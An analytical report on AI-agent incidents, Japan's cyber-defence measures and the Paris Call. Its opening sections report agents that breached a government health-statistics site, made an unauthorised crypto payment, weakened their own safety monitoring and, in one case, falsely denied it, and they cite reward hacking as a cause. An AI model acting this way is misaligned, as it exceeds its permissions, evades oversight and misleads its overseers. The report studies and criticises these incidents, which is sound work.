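The Medicare breach was one of several incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October. The cases dated from January to 6 October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. On 20 October, OpenAI reported that two agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them during routine work, and that one had then falsely denied doing so.

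Nineteen is best treated as a minimum, because OpenAI searched its own records and nobody outside the company knows how many cases the search missed. The number also doesn't give a useful rate. The review that found the Medicare breach covered "billions" of runs, so the known cases are a tiny share, but most of those runs may have given an agent no opportunity to do anything similar. A count like this also makes a company that searches thoroughly for incidents look worse than one that doesn't.

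Other developers' models have misbehaved too. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents attempting a cybersecurity challenge took unsanctioned actions on the open internet, according to Scientific American. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a wider list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. Of these, 25 involve both overstepping the task and some form of deception.

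### Minor accidents or early warnings

The direct harm from the Medicare breach was small, which is a good reason not to be very alarmed. Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister at the time, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agent had accessed only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He also said the system had not been compromised in any way, which is hard to reconcile with an outside agent writing files to the server. Albanese, more carefully, said only that there was no sign of a broader compromise of the agency's network.

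The agents' behaviour may also have a mundane explanation. OpenAI suggested that the weakening of its monitoring could be an example of "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that an agent pursues its task too stubbornly and isn't trying to escape oversight. The Hugging Face case gives this some support because, according to Fortune, OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to spend on a task that might be impossible.

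These incidents also fall short of a lasting loss of control, in which an agent might have to keep operating for months despite people trying to stop it. OpenAI found no sign that the Medicare agent had kept any access. According to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the company halted its cybersecurity tests when it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, and connected the activity to the Hugging Face attack the next day. People at OpenAI could apparently still intervene once they noticed.

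The argument from distance is the best of these, and the argument from "benign" persistence is much weaker. OpenAI offered such persistence as a possibility and said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. Besides, an agent that tries to get around every obstacle will eventually try to get around a safeguard.

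Some, including OpenAI, see the incidents as early warnings. The company called the Hugging Face hack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. On this view, the incidents did little harm mostly because of what the agents happened to target. The Medicare agent broke into a statistics website, but the same persistence on a badly secured hospital network might have exposed patient records. The delay is also a warning, because OpenAI took weeks to learn of the Medicare breach, and an off switch is of little use to someone who doesn't know there is anything to switch off. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Coker (*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026) that if one of the best-resourced laboratories can't see such a breach in real time, companies running their own agents should assume that they can't either.

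Yoshua Bengio has offered a reason to expect more of this behavior. In training, an automatic grader scores a model's attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scores well, including cheating that the grader misses. According to Forlini, Bengio wrote in September that there was reason to believe this had happened with OpenAI's agents. If he's right, the problem could get worse as models become more capable, because they would be better at cheating in ways that graders miss.

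The "early warning" reading can fit almost any incident, because small incidents can be counted as warnings and large ones as confirmation. A fairer test is whether incidents become rarer or milder as developers respond. OpenAI says it has improved its grading, extended its monitoring and cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation. Those changes should make another Medicare breach less likely, but they would not obviously have prevented the October cases, in which agents were doing ordinary coding work inside the company.

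Readers can also accept the warning and still dislike the language around it. An expert quoted by Scimex in July argued that "The AI went rogue" must not become a way for the institutions behind these systems to avoid responsibility. The Medicare case supports this argument, since people at OpenAI gave a persistent agent internet access without the usual safeguards and took a month to report what they had found.

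### Which evidence is stronger

The case for worrying about cyberattacks needs fewer assumptions. Criminals and hostile states already attack hospitals and companies, and they have good reason to use better tools. Both Epoch and a government institute have found that these tools are improving quickly. Nobody has shown how much of the damage from real attacks is due to AI, but a government would be unwise to wait for that figure before patching its systems.

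On loss of control, it is well established that agents sometimes act against their operators' intentions and that the effects can reach another country, since OpenAI and the Australian government both confirm it. The claim that operators will one day be unable to stop such an agent remains a forecast. The incidents make it more plausible, mainly because they show how late operators can notice, but no agent in them is known to have resisted a determined attempt to switch it off.

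The evidence for the two risks also comes from different sources. Outsiders with access to a model can test its hacking skill, and Japan's own institute could do some of this testing. But most of what is known about OpenAI's agents comes from OpenAI. Australia might still not know about the breach if the company had not reviewed its own records.

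## Japan's cyber defence from Claude Mythos to the emergency package

In April 2026 information about Claude Mythos Preview was public, but the Japanese government couldn't use the model. Anthropic controlled access and had started with launch partners such as Apple and JPMorganChase. Japanese banks rely on many of the same operating systems and browsers as those companies, so their systems probably had many of the same flaws. The government spent the spring seeking access and preparing for attackers to get similar models. In the autumn it dealt with a wave of break-ins, many of which may not have needed advanced AI.

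### Eight weeks to get access

The financial authorities moved first. On 24 April, 17 days after Anthropic's announcement, Satsuki Katayama, the minister for finance and financial services, called in the governor of the Bank of Japan and the heads of the three largest banks and the Tokyo Stock Exchange. A representative of the National Cybersecurity Office also attended. According to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), she told them that AI-related attacks were a threat "already upon us". The meeting approved a joint working group with the industry, Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Set up Panel to Address Risks from Claude Mythos*.

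The group planned its first session for 14 May. According to the security news site teiss, it had 36 members, ranging from megabanks to internet banks, and the security chief of Mizuho Financial Group chaired it. The Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI were also members. Including them alongside the banks their models could harm seems sensible, since only the AI companies knew what was coming next.

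The banks' access to Mythos came partly through the US government. On 12 May, megabank officials met Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who was visiting Tokyo. The American side signalled that it would favour giving them the model, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Takaichi also met Bessent, and FStech's *Japan megabanks secure access to Anthropic’s restricted AI cybersecurity model* cites a report in the business daily Nikkei that they probably discussed the model. The same day, she told her ministers to prepare banks, utilities and other essential services for AI-driven attacks. Bessent's role in these talks makes his presence at Macron's meeting in November somewhat less surprising, at least from Japan's perspective.

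On 15 May, Anthropic's head of global affairs, Michael Sellitto, met Masaaki Taira, who chairs the ruling party's cybersecurity headquarters. Taira said afterwards that the company hoped to cooperate fully, according to *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos*. A week later, Nation Thailand's *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (2026) reported that Japan would get access within two weeks.

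On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to Claude Mythos to about 150 more companies and organisations in over 15 countries, and Katayama told reporters that the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions were among them, according to *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) describes the purpose as finding weaknesses before attackers do.

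Eight weeks is quick for a government, but Epoch AI's rough estimate put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. On that estimate, about a quarter of the lead time had passed before Japan could begin. Japan also had no right to the model, and access was a foreign company's decision, apparently made with a foreign government's encouragement.

### Project YATA-Shield

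On 18 May, before it had access to Claude Mythos, the government adopted Project YATA-Shield, a cyber defence package for operators of critical infrastructure in 15 sectors, including telecommunications, finance and medicine, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure*. YATA stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI" and also recalls the Yata mirror, one of the three treasures of the Japanese imperial house. According to the health ministry's outline, *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, the idea is to see the threat as accurately as a mirror reflects.

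The government promised closer work with foreign agencies and large technology companies, technical support from Japan's AI safety institute (AISI), help with training, and better protection of its own systems. The measures would start in the financial sector, and other sectors would copy what worked there.

The package came with warnings to three audiences:

- **Infrastructure operators** should treat security as an investment that top management answers for, and should install patches quickly.
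- **Government bodies** should do the same under their own common standards, and expect audits by the National Cybersecurity Office.
- **Software makers** should use advanced AI to remove flaws before release, and should get patches to customers early when flaws turn up later.

Nine government bodies signed the notice to infrastructure operators, *AI 性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026), which names Claude Mythos Preview. They ask operators to assume that attackers will misuse such models, and that defenders and software makers will find and fix more flaws, faster. A hospital that installs patches every three months, for example, ran a tolerable risk when attackers needed weeks of skilled labour to turn a published flaw into a working attack. If a model can do that overnight, the hospital is exposed for most of the quarter, and it also has many more patches to install.

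Most of the advice would have made sense ten years ago. Operators should know what equipment they own, patch it, keep separate backups and practise restoring them. Guidance from the transport ministry (国土交通省) also usefully warns that a network with no internet connection isn't necessarily safe. Three days after the package, 坂本 (2026) reached much the same view in *今話題の Claude Mythos 騒動をまとめる*, a paper for the Daiwa Institute of Research. Sakamoto wrote that there was no decisive remedy yet, and that companies needed to change their mindset and move faster, but that the essential measures were the same. The autumn attacks largely supported this view.

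On 31 July the government followed up with a basic policy to help public bodies and infrastructure operators detect threats early, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan adopts cybersecurity policy for early threat detection* (2026).

### The active cyber defence law

Japan needed new legal powers to collect internet traffic and break into attackers' servers, though not to improve patching. It created those powers in May 2025, when the Diet passed two connected laws on active cyber defence, the policy of detecting attacks early and, where the law allows, entering and disabling the attacker's servers. The National Security Strategy of December 2022 had set the aim of matching the leading Western countries in this field, and an expert panel had worked out proposals between June and November 2024.

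In July 2025 the government turned its old cybersecurity centre into the National Cybersecurity Office, put the prime minister in charge of the cabinet's cybersecurity headquarters and made every minister a member, according to the communications ministry's 2026 white paper. Intruders had stolen email from the old centre in 2023, according to the new office's September 2025 explanation of the two laws.

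According to the same explanation, 99.4% of the attack-related traffic that police observed in 2024 came from foreign internet addresses. This figure best explains the law's design, because investigators who can see only what happens inside Japan will usually be unable to trace an attack to its source. It doesn't measure the share of attacks launched by foreigners, since someone in Japan can rent a server abroad.

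Companies that the state has designated as operators of essential infrastructure, such as electricity and gas, must tell it which important computers they have installed. If they notice an attack on one, they must report it to the minister for their industry and to the prime minister. According to *首相、サイバー対処能力強化法の改正検討を指示* (日本時事新聞, 2026), an operator files a first report "promptly", with no specific time limit given, containing whatever it knows, and another within 30 days of noticing the attack.

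According to the Cabinet Secretariat's outline of the bills, the state can obtain communications traffic data either by agreement with an infrastructure operator or without consent. In both cases, software first filters the traffic and keeps machine information, such as addresses and commands, so that officials don't read people's emails. Strict handling rules apply to the data that remains. An independent body reviews collection in advance and continues to inspect it afterwards.

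The second law lets the police disable servers used in cyberattacks. For especially sophisticated attacks from abroad, the prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to do so. Disabling a server could mean logging in to one that is controlling an attack and deleting the attack program. The officers normally need the independent commission's approval, and they must consult the foreign minister if the server is abroad. In an emergency, they can act first and notify the commission later.

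The main body of the first law, including the reporting duty, took effect on 1 October 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, but the chapters on communications data are not due to start until 22 November 2027. On 26 October Takaichi spoke of disabling servers as an option her government would choose and carry out, so that power was presumably available by then.

When the autumn wave peaked, the duty to report was less than a month old, and the government would not be able to collect traffic under the new rules for more than a year. Police could already enter hostile servers, but they first had to identify them, which the traffic data should help them do.

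### The autumn attacks

Dozens of Japanese businesses reported break-ins and possible leaks of customer data in the weeks before 26 October, according to *Takaichi vows swift response to wave of cyberattacks*, an AFP report in Japan Today. One was GMO Internet Group, a large internet company. Its founder, Masatoshi Kumagai, said a hacker had demanded $50 million from the company by 21 October.

The government was also affected. In September the Digital Agency, the ministry-level body that runs shared government IT, disclosed unauthorised access to the Government Solution Service, a work platform used across government, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府、サイバー対策に予備費約100億円* (2026).

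The total scale of the wave is uncertain. One reported figure is 260 million exposed records, which is more than twice Japan's population and so can't be a count of separate residents. Someone with accounts at a shop, a hotel chain and a phone company could be counted three times, and old or duplicate accounts would raise the total further. Records also differ a lot in how useful they are to criminals, since a leaked email address alone is a nuisance while a scan of an identity card can help a fraudster open a bank account. Neither AFP's report nor Takaichi's published remarks at the two ministerial meetings contain this or any other total. The figure is not a reliable measure of scale until somebody explains which companies it covers and how it treats duplicates.

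The government had also not publicly identified the attackers, and Takaichi's October instructions included working with allies to find out who they were. On 6 November the head of the National Police Agency ordered a joint investigation by the police of every prefecture into large leaks discovered since 1 January, according to すまほん!!'s *AIにはAIで対抗を。日本政府が推奨、サイバー攻撃「緊急対策パッケージ」* (2026). The main team is in a special cyber unit near Tokyo, and Tokyo's police lead a separate team on the GMO case. Investigating the cases jointly should help show whether the same people were behind several of them.

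### Whether the attackers used AI

The most specific claim came in October, when GMO's information security arm said attackers had used Artex, a Chinese AI security tool, in several of the hacks, according to Japan Today. Artex's developer says it made the tool to help organisations test their own defences, but attackers could plausibly use it too.

This is limited evidence, since it comes from one company, which sells security services and whose parent was itself under attack. AFP did not report how GMO's specialists recognised the tool or how much of the work it did. An attacker might have used it to scan for easy targets and done the rest by hand. Even if the claim is right, it covers only "several" cases out of dozens.

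The police order refers to intruders who misused "advanced technology" (高度な技術), which could equally mean AI or ordinary skilled hacking. No public evidence connects the attacks to Mythos Preview or any other restricted-access model.

The evidence about how the attackers got in is better. According to すまほん!!, the National Cybersecurity Office warned companies on 5 November that poor safeguards in mobile app development were among the causes of recent leaks. The web engineer Jxck (2026), discussing the government's plans in *「サイバーセキュリティ緊急対策パッケージ」の中身*, writes that many of the cases look consistent with design mistakes and outdated software, and that not all of them are feats that perhaps only AI could have managed, like the Hugging Face hack.

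This doesn't rule AI out. An agent that checks every system it can reach for basic weaknesses will find them sooner than a person would, and automation would produce roughly this kind of sudden rise in simple break-ins. One unusually successful gang could also explain the rise, as could companies checking their logs more carefully after reading about attacks on other firms. The investigators may be able to tell these explanations apart, but the public evidence isn't enough for anyone else to do so. The practical advice in the meantime is to fix basic security weaknesses, whatever caused the rise.

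### The emergency package

Takaichi gathered her ministers on 26 October and asked for a plan by the end of the following week. They delivered it on 6 November, three days before she spoke to Macron's meeting. The official agenda allowed only half an hour for discussion, from 17:15 to 17:45, so officials had clearly settled the contents beforehand. The government's chief spokesman, Minoru Kihara, had already promised a society with one of the world's highest levels of cyber resilience, according to *Japan's Emergency Package to Feature Cyber Rescue Squad* (2026).

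The package has four pillars, according to 首相官邸:

1. thorough basic security measures, with AI as one of the tools;
2. stronger gathering of information, investigation and analysis;
3. strategic responses to attacks;
4. support for victims and steps to limit the damage.

Jxck approves of the order, and of the first pillar's use of the word *mo* ("also") for AI, which puts the ordinary measures first. One of these is for companies to delete personal data they don't need, so that it can't be stolen. This requires no AI and is probably the best idea in the package for the kind of leak that prompted it. The data protection commission aims to revise its security guidelines in January 2027 to accompany the deletion measure.

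AI's largest role is in looking for flaws. Takaichi had told ministries in October to bring forward AI-assisted checks of their systems with the help of AISI. Jxck suggests that one reason to involve the institute is that a government using a powerful agent on its own computers needs to know the agent is trustworthy. This is a reasonable precaution after the OpenAI incidents of that summer, because the agent needs wide access to do a thorough job, and that access makes any mistake more damaging.

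The second pillar is meant to spread warnings between organisations. Takaichi asked ministers to collect reports from victims in every industry and pass them to the National Cybersecurity Office. This fills a gap, because the legal duty to report covers only designated infrastructure operators and would often not apply to a hacked retailer or hotel chain. She also wanted more security companies to join the official information-sharing council.

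The package also creates or expands several teams. The "top-gun" team belongs to the first pillar and the others to the third. Jxck and Jiji Press describe them as follows.

| Team | Job | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Top-gun" team | Elite testers at IPA, a public IT agency, stage mock attacks with advanced AI and train security companies | By the end of November 2026 |
| Outreach team | Studies current attacks and warns organisations that may be next | By the end of November 2026 |
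| Public-private rescue squad | Helps victims in the first stage of an attack | Secretariat by the end of March 2027 |
| Joint response team | Officials, police and military personnel go to the most serious cases | No date in either account |
| Fast forensic force | Police secure logs and other evidence before anyone loses them | No date in either account |
| "Helper" service | Existing scheme for small companies, now with help on recovery and backups | Expansion of a running service |

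The English names are approximate, and the government treats several of the Japanese ones as provisional. The division of labour makes some sense on paper, since a small shop that has lost its customer list needs different help from a power company under attack by a foreign state. The fourth pillar creates no teams and is mostly about where victims can get advice, which for individuals means their local consumer centre first. A manager dealing with an attack may not know which team to call, so the single government website that opened on 30 October, with its list of contacts, may be more useful than some of the teams.

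### Where the money goes

The cabinet released 9.96 billion yen from reserve funds on the morning of 6 November. 日本時事新聞 traced the money through the budget papers. The police get the most, 4.12 billion yen, largely for equipment and software licences. The Digital Agency gets 3.80 billion, and the Cabinet Secretariat gets 2.04 billion for licences and similar costs of AI-assisted checks on important government systems.

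The Digital Agency's share includes 3.45 billion yen for the Government Solution Service, the platform that intruders had already entered. About a third of the emergency money therefore strengthens one breached system, and about a fifth pays for using AI to look for flaws elsewhere. Both uses are defensible, but very little of this first sum reaches private companies, which suffered most of the leaks. Takaichi asked the finance minister to keep working on funds for the rest of the package, and by 7 November the government had given no total. 日本時事新聞 argued that the government should publish the full cost before the next budget.

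### Faster reports and wider monitoring

Two of Takaichi's instructions on 6 November could outlast the emergency. The first is that infrastructure operators should report attacks within hours, or at least the same day. This is only a target, and she didn't say whether the government would write a deadline into the rules or just press companies to report faster.

She also told Furukawa, the minister for cyber security, to study changes to the 2025 law that would let the government gather more information about attacks on Japan. He is also to study other major countries' practices as a guide to how the National Cybersecurity Office could detect and analyse suspicious traffic to private companies, as it already does for government bodies. A third study, under the National Security Secretariat, covers risks hidden in purchased equipment and software. Current law lets the state ask suppliers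 for documents about flaws, but suppliers only have to make an effort to comply, according to 日本時事新聞.

The main body of the law had been in force for only 36 days when Takaichi ordered work on amendments, and its chapters on communications data had not yet taken effect. The law provides for a review about three years after those chapters start, which would be around late 2030. She may be right that attackers won't wait for that timetable, but the government will be designing an extension without knowing how well the original law works.

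### Privacy, burden and staff

The most serious objection is to monitoring traffic to private companies. Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications, and traffic data can reveal private information even if nobody opens a message. A list of the addresses that connect to a clinic or a newspaper may help identify the clinic's patients or the newspaper's sources. A company's consent doesn't fully solve this, because a clinic's patients haven't agreed to the monitoring even if the clinic has.

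The government's answer is that the existing law has safeguards, including an automatic filter, handling rules and an independent commission. A draft basic policy from October 2025 also has a section on respecting the secrecy of communications. These offer more protection than a promise of restraint, but nobody has seen them work on live traffic. Takaichi did not say in her published remarks whether they would cover the new scheme, so that is the main thing to check in any bill.

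Faster reporting burdens companies in the first hours of an attack, when the few people who understand the network are trying to save it and may not yet know what the intruder took. The existing rules partly address this, since the first report need only contain what the operator knows at the time. 日本時事新聞 uses the same point to argue for a fixed deadline, which would stop companies from interpreting "promptly" in different ways. A fixed deadline seems right if the first report can be a few lines long.

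The objection about staffing has had the weakest answer so far. The new teams need people who can analyse an attack under pressure, but banks, security companies and the police all recruit from the same small group. Jxck notes that outsiders can't yet tell who will serve in the teams or what they will do. The police share of the reserve funds includes about 204 million yen for training and related costs, compared with nearly 1.6 billion yen for the largest software licence item. Advanced AI doesn't remove the need for skilled staff, since people still have to check what it finds and make the repairs.

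The government plans to borrow private specialists through the rescue squad and have the top-gun team train more of them. That should help in a few years, but this winter the plan mostly moves the same experts around. Jxck makes a fair point in its favour, that clear roles should at least stop several teams from doing the same job.

### Since the package

The first deadline was the end of November. On 27 November the government launched a unit to advise companies on cyber threats, Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt Launches Unit to Advise Firms on Cyber Threats* (2026). This appears to be the outreach team, launched on time. Its value will depend on whether it can warn companies before attackers reach them, which requires earlier victims to report attacks quickly.

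## What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

The Paris Call is about a thousand words long. After a general introduction, its signatories make three commitments, on evaluating frontier models, responsibility, and sharing information about incidents. Under each heading they make some definite promises, and elsewhere they only agree that a problem exists.

### Promises and acknowledgements

A signatory that "commits" to something in a declaration has made a promise it can break, even if no court will hear the case, while one that "recognizes" or "acknowledges" something has only accepted that it is true or deserves attention. Similarly, someone who writes "I recognize the importance of repaying debts" hasn't promised to repay any.

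The table sorts the Call's main points by who has to act and how firm each commitment is, based on the full text on Government.nl. "Governments" here means the Call's "policy makers".

| Subject | Who | Verb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common framework for evaluation and risk management | Governments, researchers, developers | are committed to |
| Publishing non-sensitive findings, creating a shared repository | All signatories | agree |
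| Role of existing networks in comparing results | All signatories | recognize |
| Compliance with national safety standards | All signatories | commit |
| Laws on responsibility for large-scale damage | Governments | recognize |
| Disclosing capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | commit |
| Supporting independent evaluation | Developers | commit, "where appropriate" |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | commit |
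| Removal of a model's safeguards | Developers | acknowledge |
| Continuous risk management and monitoring | Developers | recognize |
| Clear governance with independent oversight | Developers | are committed to working on |
| Information sharing, reporting and early warning | Governments, researchers, developers | are committed to |
| Stronger arrangements for reporting incidents | All signatories | recognize |
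| Channels for whistleblowers | Governments | commit |

Nine of the fourteen entries are promises of some kind, but several are too vague for anyone to show that a signatory broke them.

The published copies also differ by one word. The introduction in the Dutch and Élysée copies lists verification among the areas where results are urgent, along with transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but the Canadian Prime Minister's copy omits it. Canada seems to have posted its copy almost an hour before the Élysée did, so it may have used an earlier draft. Verification would mean checking that others keep their promises, which some signatories might find intrusive. The word has little practical effect, because none of the three commitments includes a procedure for verification.

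### A common way to test models

The first commitment calls for governments, researchers and developers to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework must cover both dangerous misuse and loss of control. Common technical standards and methods would support it, and these are meant to be updated as the models advance.

Two teams can test the same model and get results that aren't comparable. One team might give an agent ten attempts at breaking into a practice network while the other gives it one. Epoch AI pointed out that some early comparisons of Claude Mythos Preview were misleading partly because the testers had a weaker version of the model. A standard format may be the most useful part of the first commitment, because it could require each team to state the model version, the number of attempts and the tools the agent had.

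The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of "our evaluations" in such a format. Since companies signed too, "our" should include the tests that developers run on their own models, which outsiders often can't see. It makes sense to withhold a working method for attacking a power station, but the signatories didn't define "non-sensitive", so the wording doesn't stop a developer from calling a result sensitive because it would embarrass the company in front of customers.

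They also agree to create a public repository, which "could" hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. It has no assigned operator, budget or opening date. The international network of AI safety institutes would be an obvious host, but so far the signatories only recognize that such networks can help make methods and results comparable and accessible across regions. Countries without an institute would benefit most from this access.

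### Responsibility by role

The second commitment starts from the principle that everyone involved in AI is responsible according to their role, but it assigns specific tasks only to governments and developers of frontier models. The principle also applies to a website that distributes other people's models or a bank that runs an agent on its network, but neither has specific tasks.

The Call's toughest passage commits all signatories to ensure "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards throughout a model's life, under the oversight of national authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. But these standards are the ones that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, so there is nothing to comply with where no such standards exist. It is also unclear which country's authorities count. If a company builds a model in California and a Finnish hospital uses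 it, both the American and the Finnish authorities might claim jurisdiction, or neither might.

The commitment to independent evaluation is weaker in the developers' own list of duties. They commit to support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, later in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that now gives outsiders two days with a finished model could argue that a third day would be inconsistent with its existing practice. Some flexibility is reasonable because not every minor update needs an outside audit, but "proportionate to the risk" already allows for that. Open Magazine reported that Macron announced commitments to independent and public assessments, which is rather more than the developers agreed to.

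The promise on disclosure has fewer loopholes. Developers commit to disclose a model's capabilities, limitations and known risks, without the qualifier "where appropriate". They didn't specify who should get this information or when. A public report on release day or a confidential briefing for governments a month earlier would meet the commitment, but only the briefing would give a ministry time to patch its systems. The commitment also covers only known risks, so a company that does little testing will have few to disclose.

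Developers also commit to fail-safe mechanisms for shutting down model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. This is probably the best clause in the Call. A model can do harm long before its release, and in the Medicare breach OpenAI's own researchers were running an internal model. An outsider could also check the promise fairly easily by asking for a demonstration. However, developers didn't agree on when to use the mechanisms. The clause's examples are "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns", so a company could apply a mild restriction where others would expect it to turn the model off.

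Someone also has to notice that an agent needs stopping, and here developers only recognize the importance of good practice. The practices listed include continuous risk management, internal red-teaming, reporting lines that protect their researchers, and real-time monitoring of "emergent capabilities", which are new abilities that appear as a model develops. Monitoring for new abilities is different from monitoring what an agent is doing at a given moment, so the Medicare agent might have gone unnoticed even if developers had firmly promised to do the former. Developers also commit to "working on" a clear governance structure with adequate resources and independent oversight, but a company could work on that for years without putting it in place.

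On open-weight models, developers only acknowledge the risk that people will remove safeguards and the importance of dealing with it. A real commitment might have been to test how dangerous a model is without its safeguards before publishing the weights, since a developer can't take them back afterwards. Hugging Face and other signatories rely on open-weight models for much of their business, so a stricter clause would probably have been hard to agree on.

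Governments recognize the need for liability laws that make clear who is responsible for "large-scale damages", including when harm crosses borders. Smaller losses aren't covered. The laws are meant to protect the people affected and to give AI companies legal certainty. A law can do both, since a company that knows what it might owe can insure itself. But a law under which developers owed nothing would also give them certainty, and the signatories took no position on who should pay.

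### Warnings and whistleblowers

Under the third commitment, governments, researchers and developers are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. They describe rapid alert systems as essential and want to build on existing incident response arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. This is sensible because many countries already have a team that takes reports of hacking at any hour, and AI companies could report incidents to the same team.

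The details are much less ambitious. The signatories recognize the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They haven't agreed to create a mechanism, or even that one would be useful.

The signatories did choose a good range of things to report: serious cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and other early signs of serious harm. The information could pass between companies and governments, between governments, or between rival AI companies. Early signs would presumably include near misses. If an agent tries to switch off its monitoring and fails, no damage is done, but other developers would want to know because their agents may try the same thing. The signatories also see value in classifying incidents the same way. Otherwise, one company may file an incident as a routine bug while another reports the same kind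 of incident as an emergency.

The governments' firmest promise is on whistleblowers, for whom they commit to offer secure and confidential channels where employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds, and they should not have to fear legal or professional retaliation. The channel itself might need only a small office and a secure website. Protection from retaliation is harder, because it may take a law that overrides confidentiality agreements and stops employers from sacking people who report. Such a law would normally protect only workers in the country that passed it, so Norway, for example, could do very little to protect the job of an engineer in San Francisco who used its channel.

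### A breach abroad, step by step

Suppose a developer in Vancouver is testing an unreleased agent and asks it to collect statistics on fish prices. A Norwegian ministry's server rejects the agent's request, so the agent finds a flaw in the server and uses it to copy non-public files. Three weeks later, an engineer discovers this in old logs. The developer, Canada and Norway have all signed the Paris Call and want to honour it.

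Before the breach, the developer had to have a way to stop the agent, because the shutdown commitment covers internal use. It also had to disclose the model's capabilities and known risks, although it could argue that this duty begins only at release, because the sentence on disclosure doesn't mention internal use and the one on shutdowns does. Independent evaluation was required only "where appropriate", and the developer may have thought it was too early.

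The shutdown mechanism works throughout the three weeks, but nobody uses it. The developer doesn't break a commitment by missing the breach, because it recognized the importance of monitoring but didn't promise to do any.

Once the engineer speaks up, the company will surely stop the agent. Whether it has to tell Norway is less clear. It is committed to "information sharing" and "reporting" in general, and a company acting in good faith would tell Norway that afternoon. But the Call's only sentence about particular incidents says that signatories recognize the value of timely information on serious ones. The company's lawyers could say that a few files about fish aren't serious, or that a month is timely. Norway could reasonably complain that this goes against the spirit of the Call, but the Call sets no deadline for reporting.

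Canada has to make sure that the company complies with any safety standards the Canadian authorities have set or recognised. If none of those standards cover an agent under test, the Call doesn't oblige Canada to investigate. Nor does it clearly oblige Canada to warn Norway if Canada hears of the breach first. Canada does have to provide the whistleblower channel. An engineer who thinks her managers are keeping quiet could use it if she can describe the breach as a sign of "systemic" risk. This might be the quickest way for anyone outside the company to find out.

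The Call commits Norway to very little, even though other governments may run the same software with the same flaw. Norway has recognized the value of sharing such information with them but hasn't promised to share it. The agreement to publish findings applies to evaluations of models, which probably don't include an investigation of a hacked server. Norway would have to seek any compensation under existing law, and the damage is in any case too small for the clause on liability.

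So the only firm duties are to have a shutdown mechanism, which nobody knew to use, and a channel that an employee might or might not use. In the Medicare case, only OpenAI would have had any duties, because neither the United States nor Australia was among the original signatories. One more sentence committing developers to tell an affected government within, say, three days of discovering a breach would have helped Australia more than most of the third commitment.

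### The complaint that it lacks teeth

Stanciuc reported the day after the meeting that the French group CeSIA had criticized the Call for lacking any means of enforcement. Stanciuc also noted that the signatories had set no shared limits on risk.

CeSIA (Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA) is a small Paris think tank that works on preventing major risks from AI. In *CV Segerie 2026*, its executive director, Segerie, describes a team of seven whose international work is a "Red Lines" initiative for binding agreements. CeSIA had already shown impatience with softer texts in its newsletter on the New Delhi summit in February, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"). More than 80 countries sent official delegations to that summit, and its final declaration set out seven pillars called "chakras". CeSIA's verdict on the Paris Call was predictable,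 because an organisation that campaigns for binding limits will find almost any voluntary declaration too weak.

None of the Paris Call's commitments has a deadline, including the one to create a shared repository. Signatories don't have to report on their progress, and they face no sanction if they ignore the commitments.

The Call sets no shared risk limit, such as a rule that no developer releases a model able to break into well-defended networks until its safeguards have passed an outside test. Two governments could therefore test a model by identical methods, agree that it is alarmingly good at attacking banks, and still disagree about whether the developer may release it. In her speech, as reported, Takaichi also left this question open.

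Earlier voluntary promises had mixed results, which gives the critics some support. Developers including Google, Amazon and OpenAI agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Nine months later, speakers at the Paris summit said that responses to such international commitments had been patchy, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. One of the speakers was from Cohere, an AI company that has now signed the Paris Call. The speakers also complained that the various commitments complicated developers' work, and experts thought legislation might be needed. Companies may have become more diligent since then, but the Paris Call gives them no new incentive to keep their promises.

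The French presidency took a more favourable view, announcing in its communiqué that states, developers and researchers had committed to "concrete actions". Macron wrote on X that he aimed to make AI a form of progress for everyone, with safety guaranteed by each participant's commitment. The text has no sanctions, so "guaranteed" is too strong, and CeSIA disputes that claim.

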